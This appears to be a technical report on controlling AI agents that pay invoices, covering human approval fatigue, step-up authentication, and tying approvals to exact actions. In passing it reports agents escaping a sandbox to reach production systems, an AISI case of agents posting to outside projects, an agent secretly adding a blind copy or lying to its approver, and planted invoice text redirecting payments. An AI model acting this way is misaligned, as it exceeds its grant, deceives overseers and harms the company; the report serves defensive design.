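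The actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it will require a reason for each grant of internet access. A rule on reach could have made the missing distinction between downloading a tool and posting to an outsider's project. If the agents had needed approval before first sending anything to an outside service, a person would have had a chance to stop them earlier. The invoice agent's `payments:create` scope has the same gap, because it allows payments to anyone, while the manager meant to allow only payments to suppliers with genuine invoices.

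### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

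Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, but low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop in refusals within a session.

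Hossain and colleagues varied what the reviewer sees. Each of their 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
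| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals and doubled the time taken. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Arranging them better may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the estimated effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which a redesigned display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. Attackers can manipulate approval screens, so the screen should draw on a trusted record of the action.

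Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. They judged partly by consequences. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, which probably looked helpful.

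People stopped about 14% of the bad requests in Anthropic's experiment, 45% with Hossain and colleagues' simplest screen and 60% in Yan's simulation. These results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and participants differ too much. The share of bad requests also differed. Anthropic's experiment had only one in a whole session, while bad requests made up half of the total in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's. Reviewers who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one, and bad requests are rare in a working company.

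Reports from real use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to judge the action. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

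Repeated login prompts have been studied for longer. *DuoLungo* (2026) followed 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, through the 2024–25 academic year as they confirmed logins on their phones. Each confirmation took nearly 8 seconds on average, and 4.35% of authentications failed because the person didn't complete the step. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that over 90% of participants did not want a notification at every login, though more than 95% expected services to send some. These studies measure the burden of confirming a login, which is simpler than deciding whether to approve a payment.

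### The cost of 200 requests a day

If the invoice agents send the manager 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds, the total is

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes.

That is about a fifth of an eight-hour day, with an interruption every 2.4 minutes. Using Hossain and colleagues' median times, the total ranges from 54 minutes for the simplest screen to 129 minutes for the full log. If each approval also needed a phone confirmation like the one in *DuoLungo*, the manager would spend another 27 minutes on confirmations and fail to complete about nine of them.

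Suppose that one of the 200 requests each day is dangerous and the manager catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. The manager would stop one dangerous request every seven or eight working days, after about 12 hours of reviewing. At the 5% rate for long sessions, each catch would take 20 working days, with about 33 hours of reviewing. If a rule reduced the 200 requests to ten, the manager could spend five minutes on each, call the supplier where necessary, and finish in half the time.

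### More approvals or fewer

The argument for more approvals is that a person may know something the agent doesn't. The manager might remember that the furniture supplier always delivers before it sends an invoice, and a rule that skips the manager removes any chance of using that knowledge. The open-source maintainer in the AISI case shows that one attentive person can stop an attack. In Yan's study, asking about every action blocked more overreach than either alternative. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

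People who want fewer approvals argue that each extra prompt reduces the attention given to the others. Suppose four of the manager's 200 daily requests are dangerous. A manager who sees all 200 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops an average of 0.2 a day. If a filter passes on only 40 requests, including three of the dangerous ones, and the manager catches 17% of those three, the average rises to about 0.5, although the fourth dangerous request goes through without review. The result depends on the filter and on catch rates from a single experiment. Most of the dangerous requests still go through, so reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself.

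The point in a task at which prompts appear also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred it. As Claude Code users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they approve everything automatically rises from about 20% to over 40%, while the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to 9%. Watching and interrupting can work for code that is easy to restore, but it doesn't suit a payment, which may leave the account before anyone reacts.

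**Policies agreed in advance.** The manager could settle recurring questions once. Yan tested this by having some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach and explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and the categories were very broad. The narrower task limits that Yang and colleagues wrote did much better, so the manager would do better to specify suppliers and amounts than to set one rule for all spending.

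**Approval of a plan.** Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may also have more to disagree with in a plan. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites another system whose users approved 82% of its plans, and cautions that approval does not show how carefully anyone read them. It also cites earlier research in which people sometimes assumed that the agent had followed the plan, to save effort in reviewing the code. A plan to pay 90 invoices is therefore useful only if the gateway holds back a 91st payment, or one to a different account.

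**Automated review with escalation.** Claude Code's checker lets routine actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions back to the user. In Anthropic's first published tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The later 89% catch rate came from plainly dangerous commands, and Yang and colleagues' 54% miss rate came from ambiguous requests, so a company can't assume either figure will hold for its own invoices.

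Hossain and colleagues tried a stricter version, which traces where each file came from and blocks an action if that history is incomplete. With one of their two test agents, it cut unsafe outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a note of what is missing. This seems the best use of the manager's limited attention, because the software can stop clear violations without help.

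If two approvers each catch 45% of unsafe requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.55² = 70%. If each catches 13.6%, together they catch only 25%. Real approvers would do worse, since they see the same screen and each may rely on the other. For 200 requests, a second approver would also bring the daily review time to 200 minutes, so the company should reserve this check for rare actions such as the $200,000 payment.

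### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article does not require a person to approve each action. Its only two-person rule concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

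These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls outside it, but one that also decides which customers get credit might fall within it.

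*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the provision on automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a provider warns the manager about automation bias in its instructions, the manager's company could still set the agent to send 200 requests a day.

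## Asking the user to authenticate again

The manager signed in at 9:00, and at noon the payment agent requests a $200,000 payment to a new supplier. The agent's token is genuine, unexpired and valid for payments, but company policy requires the manager to have signed in within the last five minutes, so the payment is held until the manager signs in again. Step-up authentication means requiring more recent or stronger proof that the user is present. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), the IETF standard published as RFC 9470, defines the messages for it.

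### From refusal to retry

The payment agent first sends its request with the token it already has. The payment service finds that the manager's login is too old, refuses the payment and returns this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300"
```

An expired token also produces a 401, so the agent's software needs the error code to distinguish it from a request for the user to authenticate again. The `max_age` parameter sets the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt. A second parameter, `acr_values`, specifies the strength of authentication by listing the acceptable kinds in order of preference. For example, `acr_values="hardware-key"` might require a physical security key. These names have no universal ranking, and the payment service and the authorization server must agree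 on what each one means.

The agent's software then sends the manager's browser to the authorization server with the same limit attached:

```
https://login.company.example/authorize?client_id=payment-agent
  &response_type=code&scope=payments:create&max_age=300
```

The manager signs in, and the authorization server issues a new access token that records the time of the login in `auth_time` and the kind of login in `acr`. The agent repeats its request with this token. The payment service calculates

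age of login = current time − `auth_time`

and accepts the request if the result is no more than 300 seconds.

| Time of request | Login time in the token | Age of login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 9:00:00 | 10,800 seconds | Refused |
| 12:02:20 | 12:02:00 | 20 seconds | Accepted |
| 12:07:01 | 12:02:00 | 301 seconds | Refused |

Renewing a token does not change `auth_time`. Even if the agent had fetched its first token at 11:55, that token would still show a 9:00 login. A thief with a stolen refresh token therefore could not make the login look newer. As with expiry times, any leeway for clock error adds to the time a login counts as recent.

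Very short limits are hard to meet. One of Bertocci and Campbell's sample challenges sets `max_age` to five seconds. Their sample token was issued two seconds after the login, which would leave the agent three seconds to retry.

If the manager doesn't have the required security key, the authorization server should return an error instead of a token based on a weaker login. Otherwise the agent could keep fetching tokens that the payment service keeps refusing.

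The standard assumes that whoever receives the refusal can open the user's browser. The payment agent may not be able to, because it got its token from the invoice agent through token exchange. The invoice agent would then have to obtain the fresh token and exchange it again, and the authorization server would have to copy `auth_time` into the result. Bertocci and Campbell do not cover this handover, but they warn that a malicious service could abuse the mechanism to trigger login prompts. This is a greater concern when an agent connects to tool servers that its user has never heard of.

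### More permission without a fresh login

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol contains a "step-up authorization flow", which is easy to confuse with step-up authentication. It obtains additional permissions during a task, or scope step-up. If an agent calls a tool without the necessary scope, the tool server should respond like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
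  scope="payments:create"
```

The agent's software adds the missing scope to those it has already requested, asks the authorization server for a token that covers them all, and retries no more than a few times. The user may have to approve the new scope, but the flow does not require a new login. Software acting on its own behalf can complete the flow without a user.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Authorization* page does not include RFC 9470 in its list of standards, and it does not contain the terms `insufficient_user_authentication`, `acr_values`, `max_age` or `auth_time`. MCP's working draft still had the same scope-only flow in October 2026.

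WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells login software, illustrates the gap with a tool called `delete_production_database`. Suppose a user connects an agent to the tool server at 9:00 and grants it the scope `admin:write`. At noon the agent calls the tool, perhaps because it has misread an instruction. The token already has the required scope and passes the server's other usual checks, so the server deletes the database without starting scope step-up.

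WorkOS sells a product in this area, but the specification supports its account. A tool server could still return the RFC 9470 error without being required to, but MCP doesn't specify how the agent's software should handle it. Software that treated it as a scope error might request broader permissions instead of asking the user to authenticate again.

Support is patchy even for scope step-up. In February, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026) reported that Cursor displayed the scope error, but the user had to log out and start again to approve the new scope. The reply on Cursor's forum said it was hard to find an MCP server that used scopes this way to test against. WorkOS mentions similar complaints about other software, including some that never shows the request to the user if it holds a valid refresh token. These are individual reports, and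 Cursor may have fixed the problem since.

Bertocci and Campbell expect authorization servers that support OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, to need few or no changes for RFC 9470. WorkOS adds that servers generally support `max_age` on OpenID Connect login endpoints but not on the plain OAuth endpoints that MCP software uses.

A proposed third error, `insufficient_authorization`, covers a token that is valid but lacks the details of the particular request, such as the amount and the payee. Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues (2025) introduced it as a 403 error in *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto*, where the worked use case is an AI agent calling a tool for a user. The draft expired in January 2026. Lombardo (2026), in *New Draft*, recalled two main difficulties: the range of possible challenges was hard to define, and the challenge could not go in the response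 body because protocols such as MCP already use the body for their own messages.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft that the OAuth working group has adopted, continues the idea. It puts the challenge in the header and changes the status to 401. In one example, the header contains the encoded details of a €100 payment to a specific bank account, and the agent's software copies them into its request for a new token. The service can also include a risk profile, which could lead the authorization server to require a stronger login.

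| Error | Status | What the token lacks | What the header supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| `insufficient_scope` | 403 | A permission | The scopes needed |
| `insufficient_user_authentication` | 401 | A recent or strong enough login | `max_age`, `acr_values` |
| `insufficient_authorization` (draft) | 401 | Authority for these particulars | The details to request |

### Reaching a user who is away from the screen

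At noon the manager may be at lunch, with no browser open for the agent to redirect. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the agent contact the authorization server directly while the manager responds on another device, usually a phone. As Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify it, the agent sends the scopes it wants and something that identifies the manager, such as an email address. The server immediately returns a request number and the number of seconds until the request expires. It then prompts the phone, authenticates the manager and obtains a decision. The agent receives the result in whichever of three modes its developer has registered:

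- **Poll:** the agent checks repeatedly, by default no more than once every five seconds. A request that stays open for five minutes could take 60 checks.
- **Ping:** the server notifies a web address belonging to the agent when the result is ready, and the agent collects the token.
- **Push:** the server sends the token itself to that address.

Polling suits an agent that has no public web address. PingOne, a commercial login service, supports only polling, according to Ping Identity's *CIBA grant type*.

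CIBA is an imperfect fit for unattended agents. Its request can include `acr_values` but has no `max_age` parameter, so the agent has no standard way to pass on the payment service's five-minute limit. Under RFC 9470, the authorization server adds `auth_time` to an access token in response to `max_age`, so the company would have to make sure that tokens obtained through CIBA also include `auth_time`.

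CIBA also has an optional message, such as a short code, that appears both on the phone and on the device where the user started. If the two match, the user knows that the prompt belongs to the transaction they started. A manager at lunch has no second screen to compare, and a prompt from the payment agent looks much like one triggered by an attacker. Fernandez and colleagues provide for a secret user code to block unsolicited prompts, but the agent must ask the user for it each time and may not store it, so the code doesn't help when the user is away.

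**A web page opened from MCP.** Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a tool server can pause a call and direct the user to a web address. The agent's software must show the full address, get the user's consent and open the page where neither the software nor the model can see its contents. The payment service could use this page to require a login within the last five minutes. WorkOS recommends this approach, though MCP has no way to specify how recent the login must be. Under MCP, servers also may not use elicitation in place of ordinary authorization. Confirming an action with a user who is already authorized is probably acceptable, but WorkOS notes that the specification does not clearly separate the two uses.

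The server must verify who opens the link. Suppose an attacker with an account on the same tool server triggers a request to connect a bank and sends the link to the manager. If the manager logs in and the server doesn't check who they are, the server attaches the manager's bank access to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the server can check that the user in the browser session is the user whose agent made the call. Elicitation doesn't contact a phone by itself, so the agent's software has to display the request where the manager will notice it.

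Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. An agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause its task by setting its state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes how the pause can pass up the chain of agents until the request reaches a person. For example, when the payment agent pauses, the invoice agent can pause its own task too. The invoice agent's software could then start a CIBA request to the manager's phone.

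A2A's 2025 specification already had this state, although AGNTCY presents it as new in version 1.0, released in March 2026. The software company MuleSoft has a gateway policy for version 0.3.0 that returns an authorization request whenever a second token is missing. The response has HTTP status 200, which normally signals success, so software that checks only for 401 and 403 errors would miss the request.

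A2A standardizes how a task pauses for authentication, but according to AGNTCY, it does not specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. Each company, or the issuer of the credential, has to write those rules. Agents must not treat the pause itself as authorization, or assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task.

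### Refusal, silence and timeouts

| | User refuses | No answer yet | Time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | `access_denied` | `authorization_pending` when the agent polls | `expired_token`; the agent needs a new request |
| MCP web address | `decline`, or an outcome the server reports on retry | The retried call may wait or return another request for input | The server and the agent's software set the limit |
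| A2A | The implementation defines the result | The task stays paused | The implementation defines the limit |

In MCP, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page. If the manager opens it, sees the $200,000 and clicks "Refuse", the agent's software may already have returned `accept`. A third response, `cancel`, means that the user closed the dialog without choosing or that the browser failed to load. The server used to be able to send a notice when the user had finished, but this year's July revision removed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The software now has to repeat the original call to learn the outcome.

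CIBA can also leave an agent waiting indefinitely, because in ping and push modes the server doesn't have to notify it when a request expires. The agent should start its own timer, using the request's lifetime in seconds, which it received at the beginning.

After a refusal, the payment agent should drop the payment, record the refusal and report it to the invoice agent. It should not split the payment into smaller ones or look for another tool that can send the money. The payment service has to enforce this, because agents sometimes look for other routes. AGNTCY recounts an OpenAI security test in which agents with a legitimate task exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox, then reached production systems at the AI company Hugging Face while searching for anything that would help.

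If the manager doesn't respond, the payment should stay on hold. The agent can continue with the other 89 invoices in a month-end batch if they don't depend on this one. When the request times out, the agent should end that attempt and tell someone that the invoice is still unpaid. CIBA lets the agent make new requests and doesn't limit how many. In an example from Fernandez and colleagues, requests expire after 120 seconds, so an agent that immediately renewed each one would send the manager 30 prompts an hour. One more attempt, at a time when the manager is normally at work, seems more sensible. The agent should also check that the invoice is still due before it acts on a late approval.

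### NIST's intervals and an agent's session

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets limits on how long a user can stay signed in to a federal online service. Revision 4 of its guideline SP 800-63B, published in 2025, defines three assurance levels. Level 1 allows a single factor such as a password, level 2 requires two factors, and level 3 requires a phishing-resistant method based on a key that nobody can copy off the device.

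| Level | New login after | New login after inactivity of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (recommended) | Optional |
| 2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

The inactivity limits rely on a person who leaves the desk no longer sending requests, so they stop working when an agent uses the session. An agent that makes one call a minute never reaches the 15-minute limit, and at level 2 it could make 1,440 calls between logins. NIST's guideline partly addresses this by saying that services should not treat an access token as evidence that the user is present. A company that wants a meaningful inactivity limit has to count only the manager's own actions.

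The overall limits still work because they run from the login itself, but they can interrupt legitimate tasks. If the agent's authority ended with a 12-hour session that began at 9:00, an overnight batch would stop at 21:00 and wait until the manager logged in again. It seems better to let the manager's session end on NIST's schedule, give the agent its own narrower grant for routine work, and require a fresh login for the few actions that need one. NIST's session limits of 12 or 24 hours are far too long for a $200,000 payment, so the company has to decide how recent that login must be and set `max_age` accordingly.

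### What a fresh login proves

A fresh login is good evidence that someone who can use the manager's password or security key was present at the time, so requiring one helps protect against stolen tokens. If Salesforce had required a login within the last five minutes for bulk exports, the credential stolen in the Drift thefts would probably not have been enough to copy Cloudflare's support cases. The same rule would also have blocked any legitimate export that Drift ran unattended, so it suits rare actions better than an integration's daily work.

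A fresh login is much weaker evidence that the manager understood the payment. The challenge in RFC 9470 has no field for an amount or a payee, and the authorization server receives only the requested scope and the login requirements. Its login page may therefore require the manager to sign in without mentioning $200,000 or the new supplier. If a forged invoice led to the payment, the manager might assume that the request concerns the furniture supplier and sign in as usual. The payment service would then see a genuine user, a strong login and a recent `auth_time`.

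The login may not have been for a payment. If the manager signed in at 11:58 to read a report, the authorization server could issue a token at noon with that login time and without a new prompt, because the login is within the five-minute limit. A service that wants a deliberate response has to require more than a recent login. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complement to step-up authentication that requests approval for one specific transaction.

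One login can also cover many later calls. After the manager signs in at 12:02:00 and the first payment goes through at 12:02:20, the same token passes the five-minute check until 12:07:00. An agent making one payment a second could send another 280, each to a different new supplier, without another prompt. Reducing `max_age` to 30 seconds would cut those 280 payments to ten, but the manager and the agent would have only those 30 seconds to complete the login and the retry, and the first $200,000 would still go through.

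## Tying an approval to one exact action

The payment agent asks the manager to approve €4,000 to a lighting supplier. The manager checks the invoice and approves. Before the payment runs, text planted in another invoice leads the agent to change the account number. The payment service has a record only that the manager approved a payment, so it sends the money to a thief. This happened because nothing tied the approval to one amount and one account, even though the manager was careful and nobody stole a token.

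Programmers call this fault "time of check to time of use", because something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it arises in agents, which make one tool call after another, and the data can change between calls. A 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that the three defences in *Mind the Gap* together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The review also reports the same fault in ten open-source browser agents.

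Common agent software can also let an action change after a person has approved it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten runtimes, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and were able to measure this gap in eight. Three resisted every attempt to change the action, one failed only against an attacker who could write to its session store, and four executed the changed action. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, whereas OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed. These are default behaviours, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

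### Building the approval

The remedy is to make the approval useless for any other payment. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that does this by writing the whole action out before anyone approves it. For the lighting invoice, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "account": "NL00BANK0123456789",
  "agent": "payment-agent",
  "amount_cents": 400000,
  "currency": "EUR",
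  "expires": "2026-12-07T12:10:00Z",
  "invoice": "2217",
  "payee": "Lumen Lighting",
  "principal": "manager@company.example",
  "tool": "create_payment"
}
```

Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order. The gateway therefore converts the record to a canonical form, following an IETF specification (RFC 8785) that fixes both. It then computes a digest, or hash, of the text:

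digest = SHA-256(canonical form of the action)

The result is 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing one digit of the amount produces a completely different digest. The same amount can also produce different digests if two programs format numbers differently. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which uses a similar design, three of five sample decimals would produce a different digest in a verifier written in another language. This error blocks valid payments but doesn't let invalid ones through. Expressing amounts in whole cents avoids it.

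The gateway next uses the record to build a page that the agent can't alter, which shows the manager the payment on their phone. The manager approves with a passkey, a signing key that the phone holds. The phone signs a value computed from the digest, an approval number and a random number that the gateway uses only once. Each of these parts needs a labelled field, because if the gateway joined them without labels, approval 12 with random number 345 would look the same as approval 123 with random number 45.

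Before paying, the payment service recomputes the digest from the request it has received, verifies the signature and checks the expiry time. It accepts the approval and marks it as used in a single step, so that if two copies arrive together, only one succeeds. In ASU, the gateway normally performs the stored action itself, and an agent that resubmits different details gets an error. The gateway can instead give the agent a short-lived token containing the digest, in which case the payment service does the checking.

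| What the payment agent submits | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approved details, in a different field order | 12:04 | Paid, because the canonical form is the same |
| €4,100 instead of €4,000 | 12:04 | Refused: the digest differs |
| Another account number | 12:04 | Refused: the digest differs |
| The approved details a second time | 12:05 | Refused: the approval is used |
| The approved details for the first time | 12:11 | Refused: the approval has expired |
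| The approved details, from an invoice that was forged all along | 12:04 | Paid |

In simulated attacks, ASU stopped every attempt to change an action's details after approval or to use an approval twice. The same attacks succeeded every time when the approval named only the session.

### What the digest leaves out

A digest protects only the data it was computed from. If the record says "pay supplier 118" and the account number is only in the company's supplier file, someone could edit the file after the approval and the digest would still match. The record therefore has to include either the account number or the version of the supplier file that the manager saw. If it includes the version, the payment service must refuse to pay when the file has changed, as *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, requires. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested approvals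 that named only a version number and found that an agent could use them for a different action. After a 30-line change put the whole action into the signed approval, the services rejected all six such attempts.

A single-use approval causes a problem if the connection drops after the payment service marks it as used, because the agent can't tell whether the money went out. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a failed call still uses up the approval, so the manager would have to approve again and might pay twice. *AID-Guard* avoids this by having the payment service store the result under a key tied to the exact request. The service answers a repeated request with the stored result instead of paying again, and it refuses a different request that reuses the key.

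Many runtimes lack such protection. Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the runtimes they audited ran an approved action twice when restored to an earlier saved state and resumed.

### Who writes the approval screen

The digest doesn't help if the manager reads a false description. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to an outsider. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the request when they saw the agent's own description and refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the actual call. Across 23 test attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text.

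None of these results come from tests with people. In another simulation, the agent lied about what it was doing. An ideal approver, who compared every detail with the task, approved 54% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the card. An approver who believed the agent's text whenever it appeared approved 54% in both cases, because the card still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the explanation from the card cut that to 5%, so omitting it seems safer for payments.

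Using a separate phone instead of a trusted screen on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. But the experiments never let an attacker control that computer's display, which is when a phone should help.

### Payment rules and OAuth details

Banks dealt with this problem before agents existed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" when a payer strongly authenticates a remote electronic payment. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, which the provider may accept only once. The provider must also protect what the payer sees on the screen. Because the regulation leaves the technique open, the code need not come from the payer's own device, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) has explained.

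Dynamic linking covers less than a full digest, so an agent could change the invoice number or payment reference without invalidating the code. Businesses that pay through dedicated corporate channels, which could include the manager's company, may be exempt from strong authentication if regulators accept the channel as equally secure. Payments to a list of trusted payees can also be exempt, but the payer must authenticate to add or change a payee. The company could set the same rule for its own supplier file.

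*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a more general format that lets an application request permission for an action with specific details, instead of a broad scope such as `payments:create`. In the paper's running example, the request is for a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a particular account. The authorization server shows the user these details and attaches them to the token, and the payment service enforces them.

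This standard, RFC 9396, does not require a service to accept the token only once. The token in the example lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token, so unless the payment service keeps its own record, an agent could make the €123.50 payment repeatedly. The request also passes through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. RFC 9396 tells applications that need to prevent this to sign the request or send it directly to the authorization server. Neither step helps if the agent has already put a thief's account number in the request.

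CIBA's binding message, which the user compares on two devices, is even weaker. Fernandez and colleagues give the example `W4SCT`, a code with no connection to an amount or a payee. CIBA can also carry RFC 9396 details. A February profile from ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires both the payment details and a binding message to approve card payments.

| Mechanism | What it ties the approval to | Single use |
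|---|---|---|
| EU dynamic linking | Amount and payee | Required |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Any details the service defines | Left to the service |
| CIBA binding message | A code that the user compares | Not covered |
| AP2, user present | The seller's signed checkout | Yes, if those checking it reject repeats |
| AP2, user absent | Limits signed in advance and the agent's key | Depends on the limits and on records of past use |
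| ASU | Every argument of the call | Required |

### Purchases under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to shopping. Suppose the company's agent is buying office chairs. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs a checkout listing the chairs and the price. The agent then prepares two documents called mandates, each containing a hash of that checkout. The Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these chairs, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

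If the manager is present, they see the purchase and consent to it on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model may operate, before anyone signs the mandates. The seller compares the hash in the mandates with the hash of its own checkout. If the price has risen from €4,000 to €4,100, the new checkout has a different hash, so the old mandates don't match it.

If the manager will be away, the Trusted Surface instead shows "open" mandates with conditions, such as a permitted seller and a maximum price. These also contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them. Later the agent finds the chairs and uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for the actual checkout. The seller and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions, but the manager never sees the final basket.

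Reuse is the main difficulty with open mandates. To stop an agent from approving several purchases under one permission, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule depends on the shopping agent's compliance, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference code enforces a total budget only if the developer stores and adds up earlier spending. Without that step, two €4,000 purchases could both pass under a €5,000 budget.

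*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent and defences against replay. Kodathala and colleagues still used that version for their tests in October. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on authentication for agents and said it would develop payment specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for recording what a user authorized. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the alliance's payments group. The alliance says it will evaluate and develop both contributions further, so the eventual standard may differ from them.

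### When the details aren't settled

If some details aren't known when the manager approves an action, the approval can fix most of them and put limits on the rest. When a user ticks "allow similar" in ASU, the agent may later vary the amount up to a cap and change short free text, but never the recipient or the account. The permission has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In a simulated attack that tried to send to a new recipient, offering this option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because one careless tick also approved later uses.

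The same kind of cap works when a price can change. If the lighting supplier charges in dollars and the exchange rate shifts during lunch, a €12 difference is enough to make a strict digest check fail. A cap of €4,050 lets the payment through and limits any overcharge to €50. EU rules treat some card payments this way, tying a code to the amount the payer has agreed to let the bank hold.

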